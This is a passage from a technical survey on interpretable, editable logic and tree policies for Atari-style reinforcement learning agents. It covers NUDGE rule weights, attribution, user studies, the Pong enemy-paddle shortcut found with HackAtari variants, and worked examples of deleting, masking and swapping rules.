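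In 3Fishes, the weights partly make up for the missing size test. When a bigger fish is close by on the left, `left_to_eat` would move the agent towards it and scores at most 0.581, while `up_to_eat` would move the agent out of the way and scores 0.601. The safe action wins, but by as little as 0.02. `down_to_dodge` has the same conditions as `up_to_eat` but scores only 0.445, so it can never win if the highest score decides the action. When a smaller fish is on the left, `right_to_eat` scores 0.779 and beats `left_to_eat` at any distance, so the agent swims away from its food if the printed body is correct.

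In a control experiment with every weight set to 1.0, the agent fell to the level of random play in Loot and lost about a third of its return in GetOut. This supports the view that the agent's behaviour depends on the weights. The paper does not explain why performance dropped so much more in Loot than in GetOut, but the printed rules suggest a reason.

In GetOut, the conditions `have_key` and `not_have_key` keep the key rules and the door rules from applying together, so the weights are needed only to determine when the agent jumps. With equal weights, all four thresholds rise to 1, and the agent tends to jump too late, but it still walks to the right places.

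The key rules in Loot have no such condition. An agent that already holds a key can have a chest on its left and a second key on its right, and both rules then apply. The trained weights clearly favor chests, since the lowest door-rule weight is 0.732 and the highest key-rule weight is 0.508. With equal weights, the two directions tie whenever both objects count as fully close, and the agent may go back and forth. Recording how often the directions tie would test this explanation.

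Another possible cause is the set of action rules that the fixed-weight agents reused from NUDGE. The paper does not specify whether that set included the redundant candidates that training had suppressed. If it included starter rules that always apply, many actions would tie in every frame and the agent would play almost at random. That would fit the result in Loot but not in GetOut, where the agent still scored far above random play. So the control probably measures the loss of priorities between rules, at least in GetOut.

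### Which atoms mattered in a given frame

A rule list describes the agent's behaviour in general, but a person who has just watched the agent make a mistake wants to know what caused that move. Delfosse and colleagues use gradient attribution for this, calculating how much an action's score would change if the valuation of each input atom changed slightly. Because every step from atoms to scores is differentiable, one backward pass gives all these numbers. They use "explainable" for this ability to rank the inputs in a particular state, and call a policy "interpretable" if people can read its rules.

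For a single rule with weight $w$ and one clear best match, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial v_l} \approx w \prod_{l' \neq l} v_{l'}$$

The importance of atom $l$ is the rule's weight times the valuations of all the other atoms in the rule's body. In the example frame, the agent goes right, and the atoms with large gradients are "the agent has no key" and "the key is to the agent's right." The researchers turn these two atoms into a sentence that explains the move.

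If only one rule applies, the attribution adds little to the list because it just returns that rule's conditions. It is more useful when several rules apply or several objects match. For example, GetOut+ has five enemies, but the rule contains only the variable O2. The gradient would show which enemy made the agent jump.

The formula also shows how attribution can mislead. The atom with the lowest valuation in a body gets the largest gradient, because the product leaves out that atom's own value. In the earlier frame, with valuations of 0.8 for the agent, 0.6 for the enemy and 0.3 for their closeness, a weight of 0.574 gives gradients of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.28, so the condition that holds least appears most important. This ranking is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change in closeness would alter the score most, but wrong as an account of what supported the action.

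An atom can get a large gradient even when it is completely false. If the enemy is far away and `closeby` is 0, the gradient of the jump score with respect to `closeby` is still 0.574, and the two `type` atoms get 0. But if two conditions of a rule are false, every gradient in its body is 0. For example, if the agent has no key and the door is on its left, the attribution for `right_go_to_door` is blank. Someone who wants to know why the agent did not take an action can therefore miss a rule that would apply if only two conditions changed.

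Two enemies at the same distance cause a similar problem. The soft-or divides the gradient equally between them, so each appears half as important as a single enemy would. Removing either one would not change the decision, because the other would still be there.

The attribution also treats the atoms as independent. In the game, `have_key` rises exactly when `not_have_key` falls, so a gradient for one alone describes a change that cannot happen. The gradients of the chosen action's score also leave out the other actions. In GetOut, the agent may go right partly because the enemy is not close enough for a jump, but the score for going right does not depend on the enemy, so a person has to look at the gradients of the jump score too to see this reason.

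Delfosse and colleagues applied the same method to a neural agent in the same frame. Its most important inputs were the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal velocity (1.21), the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). They argue that the agent's own position should be on this list and that the key's velocity is irrelevant. They conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations.

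The comparison favours NUDGE for someone who has to correct the policy, because each of NUDGE's important atoms belongs to a rule they can change. It doesn't show that the neural agent bases its decisions on the key's velocity. If the key never moves during training, its velocity never varies, so the network can have a large gradient for that input without any effect on its play. The paper also shows explanations for only a few frames and includes no survey of whether people found them helpful.

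### How practitioners rated a logic policy

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, asked people about NUDGE. Their own method, INTERPRETER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural agent and prints it as a short Python program of nested if-else statements. Each test compares one object property, or the difference between two, with a fixed number.

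Nineteen machine-learning practitioners looked at four policies for Pong. One was a set of polynomial equations from a system called INSIGHT, one was a long list of SCoBots rules with numerical thresholds, one was a NUDGE policy of nine weighted rules, and the last was an INTERPRETER program. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four questions:

- For explainability, whether they could tell how much each property of the state matters to the decision.
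- For interpretability, whether they could follow how the policy uses each element to select an action.
- For trust, whether they could check that the agent acts correctly and for the right reasons.
- For adjustment, how easily they could correct the policy if it played badly.

INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all the measures, and NUDGE came second. So practitioners who saw both formats rated weighted logic rules below ordinary code, but above polynomial equations and long threshold lists.

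The ranking is plausible. To find the next move with the Python program, a person follows one path and makes at most four comparisons. With the NUDGE policy, they must evaluate all nine rules, multiply each result by its weight and combine the results for each action. Machine-learning practitioners also read Python every day, and few read logic clauses. People trained in logic might rank the two differently.

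However, the study is weak evidence about understanding. The questionnaire stated that participants did "not have to carefully read" the policies and needed only to grasp the principle of each. It asked only for opinions and didn't require anyone to predict a move, find a mistake or make a change, so the adjustment score measures how easy people expected a correction to be.

The policies were not presented quite equally either. The SCoBots rules kept the game's action names, LEFT and RIGHT, which participants had to translate into down and up. The INTERPRETER program originally used the same names, but the questionnaire showed it with UP and DOWN. Participants also saw the INTERPRETER program last, after three policies that looked more complicated.

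The form required participants to give their names, which may have made them kinder to the researchers' own method. Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote the INTERPRETER, NUDGE and SCoBots papers, so three of the four policies came from overlapping teams. The overlap gives no obvious reason to rate NUDGE unfairly, but an independent group would be better placed to compare the methods.

Kohler and colleagues also used speed as a sign of interpretability, reasoning that a policy that takes less computation is easier for a person to work through. They report an average of 79 microseconds per decision for the Python programs, 236 for the same kind of tree in a standard software library and 466 for neural networks. The 79 is probably a misplaced decimal point, because their own detailed measurements average about 8 microseconds for the programs. The larger problem is that the program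 is only a printed version of the tree, so any difference in speed between the two formats comes from the software and doesn't show how hard the logic is to follow.

### Measuring readability without readers

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) deal with this problem by translating every policy into plain Python that runs one operation at a time. They then measure simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a policy's action from the state, without using participants. They estimate the effort of computing one action from the time the program takes to make a decision, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the program's size in bytes.

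They applied this to roughly 40,000 policies that imitate neural agents. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test combinations of properties, and small neural networks. Without the common translation, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when one had far more parameters than another. After translation, the time measure agreed with earlier user studies that had found trees easier to understand than neural networks. The size measure sometimes favoured the networks, because a person has to read every branch of a large tree to know the whole policy but follows only one branch to find an action.

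The best compromise between score and readability also depended on the task. It was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. None of the compact policies could solve Seaquest, where the state has 180 dimensions, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of dimensions was also the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute. This suggests that readable policies are hardest to get in the games where a person would most need them.

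Kohler and colleagues did not test logic policies, and their size measure would suit such policies badly. A rule such as "jump if an enemy is close" covers any number of enemies in one line. In plain Python, the rule becomes a loop over pairs of objects, and writing out each step of the loop makes the program longer with every object on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that the size of a policy with such loops would change during a game. A person doesn't have to reread the rule for each enemy, so the measure would penalize first-order rules for the feature that keeps them short.

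The time measure fits better because a person who follows NUDGE by hand must check every rule before knowing which action it selects, so the effort grows with the number of rules. But neither measure accounts for whether the reader understands the terms. A program with the condition `left_to_eat` and one with the condition `rule_7` can take equally long to run, although the first name may mislead the reader about what the agent does.

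### Can people use learned rules?

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding by having them act on what they had learned. Their program learned logic rules for winning noughts and crosses. Because many people already play that game well, the researchers disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond one to one with the lines of noughts and crosses.

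The rules describe positions in terms of pairs, where a pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third place is free. To win in two moves, the player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three moves, the player creates exactly one pair, the opponent removes it, and the player must then be able to win in two moves from the new position.

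Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, then trained on 9 examples and finally answered 15 more questions. During training, everyone was told which moves were correct. Half also received explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had made from the learned rules. The main comparison had 29 people in each group, all recruited online and selected because their scores before training were neither very high nor very low.

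The explanations had no clear effect on performance in positions that could be won in one move. For wins in two moves, people with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, their performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, because only the harmful effect remains significant under a strict correction for the three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

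Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule helps people if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental work to apply than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no work, because the player can just look for a winning move. The three-move rule saves work in principle, but it expands to seven clauses when every predicate is replaced by its definition. The researchers estimated from participants' written answers that the online group could handle about two clauses and a group of students about four.

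Those written answers were mostly poor. In another online group that received explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of a two-move win met the researchers' standard for a good answer, and nobody in any group described a three-move win well. Some people may therefore have learned to pick the right move without being able to state the rule.

The evidence for the window is limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and a comparison among nine students in the Island Game found no significant one. Participants never saw the raw logic clauses, and the experiment measured how well they played, not whether they could predict or correct the program. Still, the rules were correct and written in familiar words, and people who received the longest one played worse, so a readable format does not ensure that readers will benefit.

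NUDGE's printed policies are easier to read than the three-move rule in one respect. Each rule refers only to the current frame, and none depends on another's conclusion, so a person can check them one at a time. But NUDGE's rules have weights, which the Island Game rules did not. Someone who wants to predict the GetOut agent has to keep five rules in mind and work out which of two partly satisfied rules scores higher.

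A direct test of understanding could use this difficulty. Participants would see a frame in which the agent holds the key, the door is on its right and an enemy is approaching. They would predict the next move, then choose a change that makes the agent jump earlier. The words of the rules alone would give them no reason to expect a late jump, but by comparing 0.562 with 0.574 they could find the cause and lower the weight for walking to the door.

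## Finding the rule that carries a shortcut

An agent can score highly while relying on a shortcut. In Pong, the score is points won minus points lost, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained one SCoBots agent with full information and another that could not see the enemy paddle. They averaged 17.2 and 17.5 respectively, both above the human reference score of 14.6. But the first agent chose its moves largely by the enemy paddle's position, and when the researchers hid that paddle, it played at the level of a random agent.

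### How the Pong shortcut came to light

SCoBots agents learn with a small neural network, which Delfosse and colleagues convert into a decision tree so they can trace the path to each move. In one Pong frame, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This made no sense to them until they watched the enemy paddle closely and noticed that it follows the ball.

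They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6 per cent. Kohler and colleagues later put it at 99.9 per cent, slightly more than the measurement supports. Either figure is high enough for the agent to play using the enemy's height in place of the ball's. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which the agent's paddle can move, a correlation of 99.6 per cent means that predicting it from the enemy's height gives a typical error of about 4 pixels, and the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. The enemy is also the steadier signal, because the ball flickers on the screen.

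Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the shortcut. For neural agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were trying to hit the ball past its opponent. A map shows that an object matters but not how the agent uses it. A decision tree or logic rule also shows the relation between objects, so a reader can tell whether the agent moves because "the enemy is higher than the player" or because "the ball is higher than the player".

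### Breaking the link between paddle and ball

Delfosse and colleagues tested their suspicion with two game variants. In NoEnemy, the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. Both the neural and SCoBots agents dropped to random play. This result is slightly ambiguous, because the agents had never played without a visible enemy and might have failed for that reason alone. In LazyEnemy, the enemy stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates the ball's height.

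Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain how LazyEnemy works. The source code of Atari games is not public, so they change the game through its memory. One memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that speed shows the ball moving towards the agent, their program overwrites the enemy's vertical position with its previous value. They tested six neural agents that had trained only on ordinary Pong. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are descendants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method built for large-scale training. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

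| Agent | Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The variant is not harder, since people who tried it after practising on ordinary Pong improved their scores. The exception, IMPALA, has overlapping uncertainty ranges for the two games, so there is no clear sign that it relied on the enemy, although it was also much weaker than most of the others in ordinary Pong. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable, and anyone correcting an agent has to check whether that agent uses it.

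### Nine rules for Pong

The appendix to the INTERPRETER paper contains the NUDGE policy for Pong that Kohler and colleagues showed to the practitioners in their survey. The player's paddle is on the right, and `NOOP` means doing nothing. The table gives the conditions of the policy's nine rules in words.

| Weight | Action | What the body requires | Mentions the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | `UP` | The ball is higher than the player and moving right | No |
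| 0.42 | `UP` | The ball's projected height is above the player | No |
| 0.25 | `UP` | The enemy's projected height is above the player | Yes |
| 0.47 | `DOWN` | The ball is lower than the player and moving right | No |
| 0.32 | `DOWN` | The ball's projected height is below the enemy, and the ball is moving right | Yes |
| 0.21 | `DOWN` | The ball's projected height is below the player, and the ball is moving right | No |
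| 0.23 | `NOOP` | The ball is close to the enemy | Yes |
| 0.03 | `NOOP` | The ball is close to the player | No |
| 0.01 | `NOOP` | One ball is higher than another | No |

The rules compute the projected height with the function `proj_y`, which the questionnaire does not define. It probably gives the height at which one object would reach the other's side of the screen. The enemy paddle only moves up and down, so its projected height is almost certainly its own height. The `UP` rule at 0.25 then means "go up if the enemy is higher than the player", which looks exactly like the shortcut.

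The `DOWN` rule at 0.32 is stranger because it moves the paddle down when the approaching ball is lower than the enemy, without checking where the player is. One explanation is that the enemy lags slightly behind the ball, so a ball below the enemy is usually moving down. The enemy's position would then serve as a signal of the ball's direction. The `NOOP` rule at 0.23 keeps the paddle still while the ball is near the enemy, which seems harmless because the ball is then at the far side of the screen.

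An agent's rules can mention the enemy without the agent depending on it, because another rule may outweigh the one that mentions it. Suppose each condition is clearly true or false, and the action with the highest score wins, as the questionnaire states. If the ball is approaching and higher than the player, `UP` scores at least 0.38 from the ball alone, while `DOWN` scores at most 0.32. If the approaching ball is lower, `DOWN` scores 0.47, and the enemy can raise `UP` only to 0.25. In both cases the paddle moves towards the ball, wherever the enemy is.

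The rules that mention the enemy can determine the move when the ball is almost level with the paddle, or when it is moving away and none of the `DOWN` rules apply. This policy should therefore lose much less in LazyEnemy than the neural agents did, judging by the printed weights. Kohler and colleagues report no LazyEnemy score for it, so this prediction is untested.

Kohler and colleagues' own small Pong program, by contrast, mentions the enemy in only one of its six tests, but in many frames with the ball on the enemy's side, that test alone chooses between up and down. Replacing the enemy's height with the ball's in this test prevented the drop in LazyEnemy. Counting mentions of the enemy would have made the program look safer than the nine rules. Ranking inputs by importance would not have helped either, because they found that the vertical distance between the player and the ball mattered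 most in this program.

### Tracing the shortcut to one rule

The search for a shortcut starts with a list of the objects and relations in each rule. A person then considers whether someone playing the game properly would need each one. In the Pong policy, this takes a minute or two and turns up three possible shortcuts.

The list can miss a shortcut that leaves something out. Delfosse and colleagues cite CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level. As a logic rule, this behaviour might just be "go right", which contains no suspicious object. The valuation functions can also hide a dependence, since the name `proj_y` alone does not show which objects its code uses.

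The next step is to log which rule wins, and so decides the move, in each frame of ordinary play. Suspect rules that often win need testing before those that never come close. The log for the Pong policy should show the enemy rules winning mainly when the ball is level with the paddle or moving away.

However, two cues that nearly always agree are hard to separate in an ordinary game. When the ball and the enemy are both higher than the player, both kinds of `UP` rule apply, and the log records the ball rule as the winner because its weight is larger. The log does not show what the agent would do if the enemy were somewhere else. A rule that rarely wins can also matter a great deal if it wins just before the ball arrives, so the frames before each lost point are worth examining separately.

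Separating the two cues requires a variant of the game that breaks the correlation between them. A good variant is no harder than the original, because otherwise a drop in performance may only reflect the added difficulty. It should also keep the inputs familiar, which LazyEnemy does better than NoEnemy.

A variant tests only the situations it changes. LazyEnemy stops the enemy while the ball approaches the agent, but the `UP` rule at 0.25 mostly influences the agent while the ball is moving away, when the enemy still follows the ball. The agent could pass the test and still use the enemy's position to place itself between shots. If the agent reads a list of objects, a person could instead falsify the enemy's position in that list without changing the game, which would also cover the frames where the ball is moving away.

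The last step is to remove each suspect rule and play both versions of the game again, because the two results together are more informative than either alone.

| Ordinary game without the rule | Variant without the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score rises | The rule carries a shortcut the agent profits from |
| No change | Score rises | The rule carries a shortcut the agent can do without |
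| Score falls | Score falls | The rule does useful work in both games |
| No change | No change | The rule is idle, or another rule covers for it |

The last row shows the main way this step can mislead. If two rules carry the same shortcut, removing either one may change nothing, so suspects should also be removed together. Three suspects give eight combinations, or sixteen sets of games, and none requires training. Noise is a more practical problem. Blüml and colleagues ran 30 games for each setting and still had a range of 1 to 10 for IMPALA in LazyEnemy, so a rule that changes the score by two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

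In their SCoBots work, Delfosse and colleagues read the tree and built the variants, but then hid the enemy and trained a new agent instead of changing a condition in the old one. Their evidence therefore connects the failure to the enemy as an object, and only the decision tree links the failure to a particular condition.

### When there is no faulty rule to find

In both Seaquest and Kangaroo, the points reward the wrong behaviour. The SCoBots agent without guidance averaged 2777 in Kangaroo, close to the human score of 3035, but failed to complete the level. Its rules for punching monkeys would look reasonable to a reader, because the monkeys are real enemies. The policy is flawed because nothing in it takes the kangaroo up to her joey.

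The Seaquest manual tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible. According to Kohler and colleagues, the game rewards killing enemies but gives no reward for each diver saved. Their program for the game brought at least one diver to the surface in only 18.6 per cent of cases. Almost every move it can return includes firing. Two of its tests mention a diver, but both compare the diver's height with a shark's, so someone searching the program for "diver" might wrongly conclude that it handles rescues.

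The search for a suspect rule fails here because a missing rule never appears in a log and can't be removed. Instead, a person has to write down what the agent should achieve and check that some rule leads to each goal. It also helps to measure the goal directly, as Delfosse and colleagues did by counting completed levels. In both games the remedy is to add a rule or a new reward.

Variants can expose these faults too, if they remove the source of the easy points. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, leaving a safe path to the joey. DQN fell from 9669 points to 19 and PPO from 13,525 to 0. In Seaquest without enemies, PPO fell from 1836 to 0 and M-DQN from 18,170 to 1392. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the agents can no longer score by punching monkeys or shooting enemies. But people's scores rose in both variants, so points were still available.

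Blüml and colleagues treat such drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That explanation fits Pong better than Kangaroo, where the agents had probably never learned to climb. Both faults produce similar scores, so someone has to watch the games or read the policy to tell them apart.

### Simplified games and object-based agents

These variants belong to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 changes to over 33 Atari games. Most of the changes make a game easier or should make no difference to a person. Blüml and colleagues tested this on well over a hundred people recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and a variant of it for 15 more. Scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in BankHeist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the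 player, and clearly lower in MsPacman, where it changes the maze.

The neural agents did far worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. A few of the comparisons are unfair to the agents, such as the one in BankHeist, where adding police does not simplify the game. Others are fairer. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the researchers changed only the player's colour, to red.

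Changes of colour barely affected agents that work from a list of objects. SCoBots agents lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games, and their overall loss of 20 per cent was the smallest of any agent tested. But all the object-based agents had large drops in most games where the variant changed how objects behave, as the Pong case would suggest. An object list removes shortcuts that depend on the look of the screen, but it keeps the positions of objects, including the height of the enemy paddle.

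The symbolic agents in this comparison used decision trees. Blüml and colleagues did not include NUDGE or BlendRL, so whether first-order rules hold up better remains open. The vocabulary for the nine Pong rules included the enemy, which three of the rules used. Leaving the enemy out of the vocabulary would have kept the Pong shortcut out of the rules.

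## Deleting, replacing and adding rules

Leaving the enemy out of the vocabulary prevents the Pong shortcut only if it is done before training. Once an agent has learned the shortcut, someone has to edit the policy itself. Each edit changes a few numbers in the forward pass, so a person can calculate its effect on a given frame before playing any games. The table lists the usual edits. It assumes that the smoothing parameter γ is small, which makes the soft-or nearly a plain maximum, and that each rule has its own weight vector, except in the last row.

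| Edit | Effect on the action's score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | Falls to the next strongest rule for that action, if the deleted rule was the strongest | Another action may win, or no rule may apply |
| Remove a condition | Rises or stays the same | The rule may match objects it was never meant for |
| Add a condition | Falls or stays the same | The rule gets weaker even where the new condition nearly holds |
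| Swap a predicate | Can go either way | The weight still comes from training with the old predicate |
| Add a rule | Rises or stays the same | A stronger rule for another action may still win |
| Raise a weight | Rises or stays the same | Other rules in the same weight vector lose weight |

### Deleting the enemy rule in Pong

In the nine-rule Pong policy, the rule "go up if the enemy is higher than the player" has a weight of 0.25. Kohler and colleagues print the rules and weights but no valuations, so the valuations here are invented for illustration.

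Suppose the ball is moving left, away from the agent. All three `DOWN` rules and one of the `UP` rules require it to be moving right, so they contribute nothing. The enemy is clearly higher than the player, so the body of the enemy rule has a valuation of 0.9. The ball's projected height is probably not above the player, so the body of the projected-ball rule has a valuation of 0.1. The ball is some way from the enemy, which gives the body of the rule for keeping still a valuation of 0.2. All other bodies have a valuation of 0.

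The enemy rule contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 to `UP`, and the projected-ball rule contributes 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042. The soft-or keeps roughly the larger of the two. `NOOP` scores 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.046.

| Rules deleted | `UP` | `NOOP` | `DOWN` | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.046 | 0 | `UP` |
| The enemy rule | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0 | `NOOP` |
| The enemy rule and the keep-still rule | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | `UP` |

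Deleting the enemy rule makes the paddle stay still instead of following the enemy up. But the rule that now determines the move, "keep still if the ball is close to the enemy", also depends on the enemy. Deleting that rule too makes the paddle go up again, this time because of the ball. Someone who compared only the moves before and after both deletions would conclude that the deletions had no effect.

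The margin in the second row is also tiny. If `closeby` were 0.18 instead of 0.2, `NOOP` would score 0.041 and `UP` would win again. When no condition clearly holds, the move depends on valuations near zero, which the person who wrote the valuation functions may never have considered.

Deleting the enemy rule has no effect while the ball is approaching and clearly above or below the player, because the ball rules already outweigh the enemy rule.

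Deleting the enemy rule only partly fixes another fault in the policy. Every `DOWN` rule requires the ball to be moving right, so while the ball is moving away, the rules can move the paddle up but not down. Without the enemy rule, the paddle drifts up less often. To remove the imbalance, a person would have to add a matching `DOWN` rule or restrict the projected-ball rule for `UP` to times when the ball is moving right.

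### Greedy and sampled play

These results assume greedy play, in which the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, as Kohler and colleagues describe for the Pong policy. If the agent instead samples its actions from a softmax over the scores, the same deletion lowers the chance of `UP` only from about 38 per cent to 34 per cent, because a plain softmax over scores between 0 and 1 gives a fairly flat distribution. Even `DOWN`, which no rule supports, has a chance of about 30 per cent before the deletion.

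Many programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and a low temperature makes the highest-scoring action more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0.05, the deletion would cut the chance of `UP` from 96 per cent to 40 per cent. The same edit can therefore have a small or large effect depending on the temperature, which is not part of the rules.

Delfosse and colleagues give no temperature for NUDGE. They describe sampling during training, but in their appendix they explain one move by its rule having the highest evaluation, which suggests greedy play. It helps to check the temperature and the way moves are chosen in the program before measuring an edit, because with a plain softmax, a test could easily miss the effect of deleting an important rule.

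The value of γ, which is also unreported, can affect the result too. The soft-or of $n$ rules that all score 0 is $\gamma \log n$, so an action gets a small bonus that grows with its number of rules, even if none applies. For three rules, the bonus is about 0.01 at γ = 0.01 and about 0.11 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.1, removing the enemy rule from the list would lower `UP` to 0.093, below the 0.110 that `DOWN` gets for its three inactive rules. Keeping the rule in the list but fixing its contribution at 0 would leave `UP` at 0.126, above `DOWN`.

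### Two ways to delete inside a weight vector

The printed Pong policy has one number per rule. In NUDGE, each number is the rule's share of a weight vector, so deleting a rule raises the question of what happens to its share.

Suppose a vector gives three rules the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and someone wants to delete the first rule. One way is to set its weight to zero after the softmax. The other two weights don't change, so the vector now sums to 0.4.

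The other way is to mask the rule, which means setting its raw weight to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then have to sum to 1 again, so each one becomes

$$w'_i = \frac{w_i}{1 - w_{\text{deleted}}}$$

and the two rules rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Removing the rule from the candidate list and recomputing the softmax has the same effect, so a person who simply deletes a line and reloads the policy may strengthen the other rules without meaning to.

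This can make the unwanted behaviour worse. Suppose the rule at 0.6 is "jump if an enemy is close" and the one at 0.3 is the starter rule for jumping, which applies whether or not the enemy is close. Zeroing the first rule leaves jumping with a score of 0.3 in every frame. Masking it raises that score to 0.75, well above the 0.562 of the strongest walking rule in GetOut, so the agent now jumps all the time.

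This risk grows as training concentrates a vector's weight on fewer rules. One Loot rule has a weight of 0.995, so masking it would multiply the weights of all the other candidates in its vector by 200, and rules that training had almost switched off would then share all the weight. NUDGE's own pruning removes rules with low weights, for which the choice of method matters much less. In the example, masking the rule with a weight of 0.1 would raise the other two only to 0.67 and 0.33.

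Zeroing is the better way to test whether a rule encodes a shortcut, because it changes only that rule. Zeroing has to cover every weight vector, since a rule can have weight in several. If a rule has a weight of 0.6 in one vector and 0.2 in another, zeroing only the first still leaves a contribution of up to 0.2.

Changing a weight raises the same issue. To move a rule from weight $w$ to weight $p$ while keeping the proportions among the others, a person adds

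$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

to its raw weight. In GetOut, raising the rule for going right to the key from 0.291 to 0.5 takes an increase of about 0.89. All the other candidates in that vector then keep about 71 per cent of their former weight. If training resumes afterwards, it can move the new weight back, whereas a rule that is no longer among the candidates cannot return.

### Adding and removing conditions

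Because a body is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, removing a condition never lowers its value. In the example frame with valuations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, removing `closeby` from the jump rule raises its body from 0.144 to 0.48. When the agent and the enemy are recognised with certainty, the shortened rule contributes its full 0.574 in every frame. That beats all four walking rules, so the agent never walks under greedy play.

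Removing a condition can also let a variable match more objects. The logic half of the Kangaroo agent that Shindo and colleagues trained includes this rule:

```
0.74 right(X) :- left_of(Player,Ladder), same_floor(Player,Ladder).
```

A similar rule, with a weight of 0.73, sends the agent up when it is on a ladder on its own floor. If someone removed `same_floor` from the first rule to simplify it, `Ladder` could stand for any ladder in the level, and the soft-or would pick the best match. When the agent had reached the correct ladder, going right would still score 0.74 if another floor had a ladder further to the right, so the logic policy would favour walking past the correct ladder over climbing it.

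Adding a condition narrows a rule, which can repair one that applies too widely. In 3Fishes, `left_to_eat` sends the agent towards any nearby fish on its left. Adding `is_bigger_than(O1,O2)`, which requires the agent to be bigger than the fish, would stop the agent from swimming towards a fish that can eat it.

Adding a condition to a rule weakens the rule whenever the condition's valuation is below 1. Suppose someone wants the GetOut agent to jump only over enemies on the ground and adds a predicate for this, with a valuation of 0.9 for an enemy that is plainly on the ground. The jump rule can then score at most 0.574 × 0.9 = 0.517. This is less than the 0.562 for walking right to the door, so the agent would no longer jump at all on that walk. A valuation function that reaches 1 in clear cases avoids the problem, as does a small increase in the rule's weight.

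### Swapping one predicate for another

Delfosse and colleagues adapted their agent to 3Fishes-C, where colour takes the place of size, by replacing the "is bigger" atom with a "same colour" atom, without retraining. None of the predicates permitted for 3Fishes concerns colour, so someone also had to supply a valuation function for the new predicate.

The valuation of "is bigger" depends on the order of its arguments, but that of "same colour" does not. In the printed rules, `is_bigger_than(O1,O2)` means that the agent is bigger than the other fish, and `is_bigger_than(O2,O1)` means that the other fish is bigger. If a person replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" everywhere in the printed list, `down_to_dodge` would apply to green fish, which the agent is supposed to eat. A red fish close by on the left would activate only `left_to_eat`, and the agent would swim into it.

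The edited agent still scored well in 3Fishes-C. Either the researchers changed more than their description suggests, for example by using "different colour" in the dodging rules, or the printed rules are not exactly the ones the agent used. Either way, a swap is safe only if the new predicate has the same direction as the old one, or if the person making it checks each rule separately.

In the Pong policy, the effect of changing a rule depends heavily on the other rules. Replacing the enemy with the ball in the `UP` rule with weight 0.25 turns it into "go up if the ball's projected height is above the player". The policy already has that rule with a weight of 0.42, so the weaker copy has almost no influence and the swap amounts to a deletion.

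The `DOWN` rule at 0.32 applies when an approaching ball's projected height is below the enemy. Replacing the enemy with the player also turns this rule into a copy of an existing one, but the existing one has a weight of only 0.21, so the swap in effect raises that weight to 0.32. Suppose the ball is approaching from above the paddle but will clearly arrive below it. The `UP` rule at 0.38 still applies because the ball is currently higher. With the swapped rule, `DOWN` outweighs `UP` once the valuation of "the ball is higher than the player" falls below 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84. If the person had deleted the rule instead, the valuation would have to fall below about 0.55, so the swap makes the paddle start moving down earlier.

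Swapping a variable in an if-else program has more predictable consequences than changing a logic rule, which then has to compete again with all the other rules. When Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in their Pong program, the changed test kept its place in the tree and still controlled the same branch.

### Adding a rule

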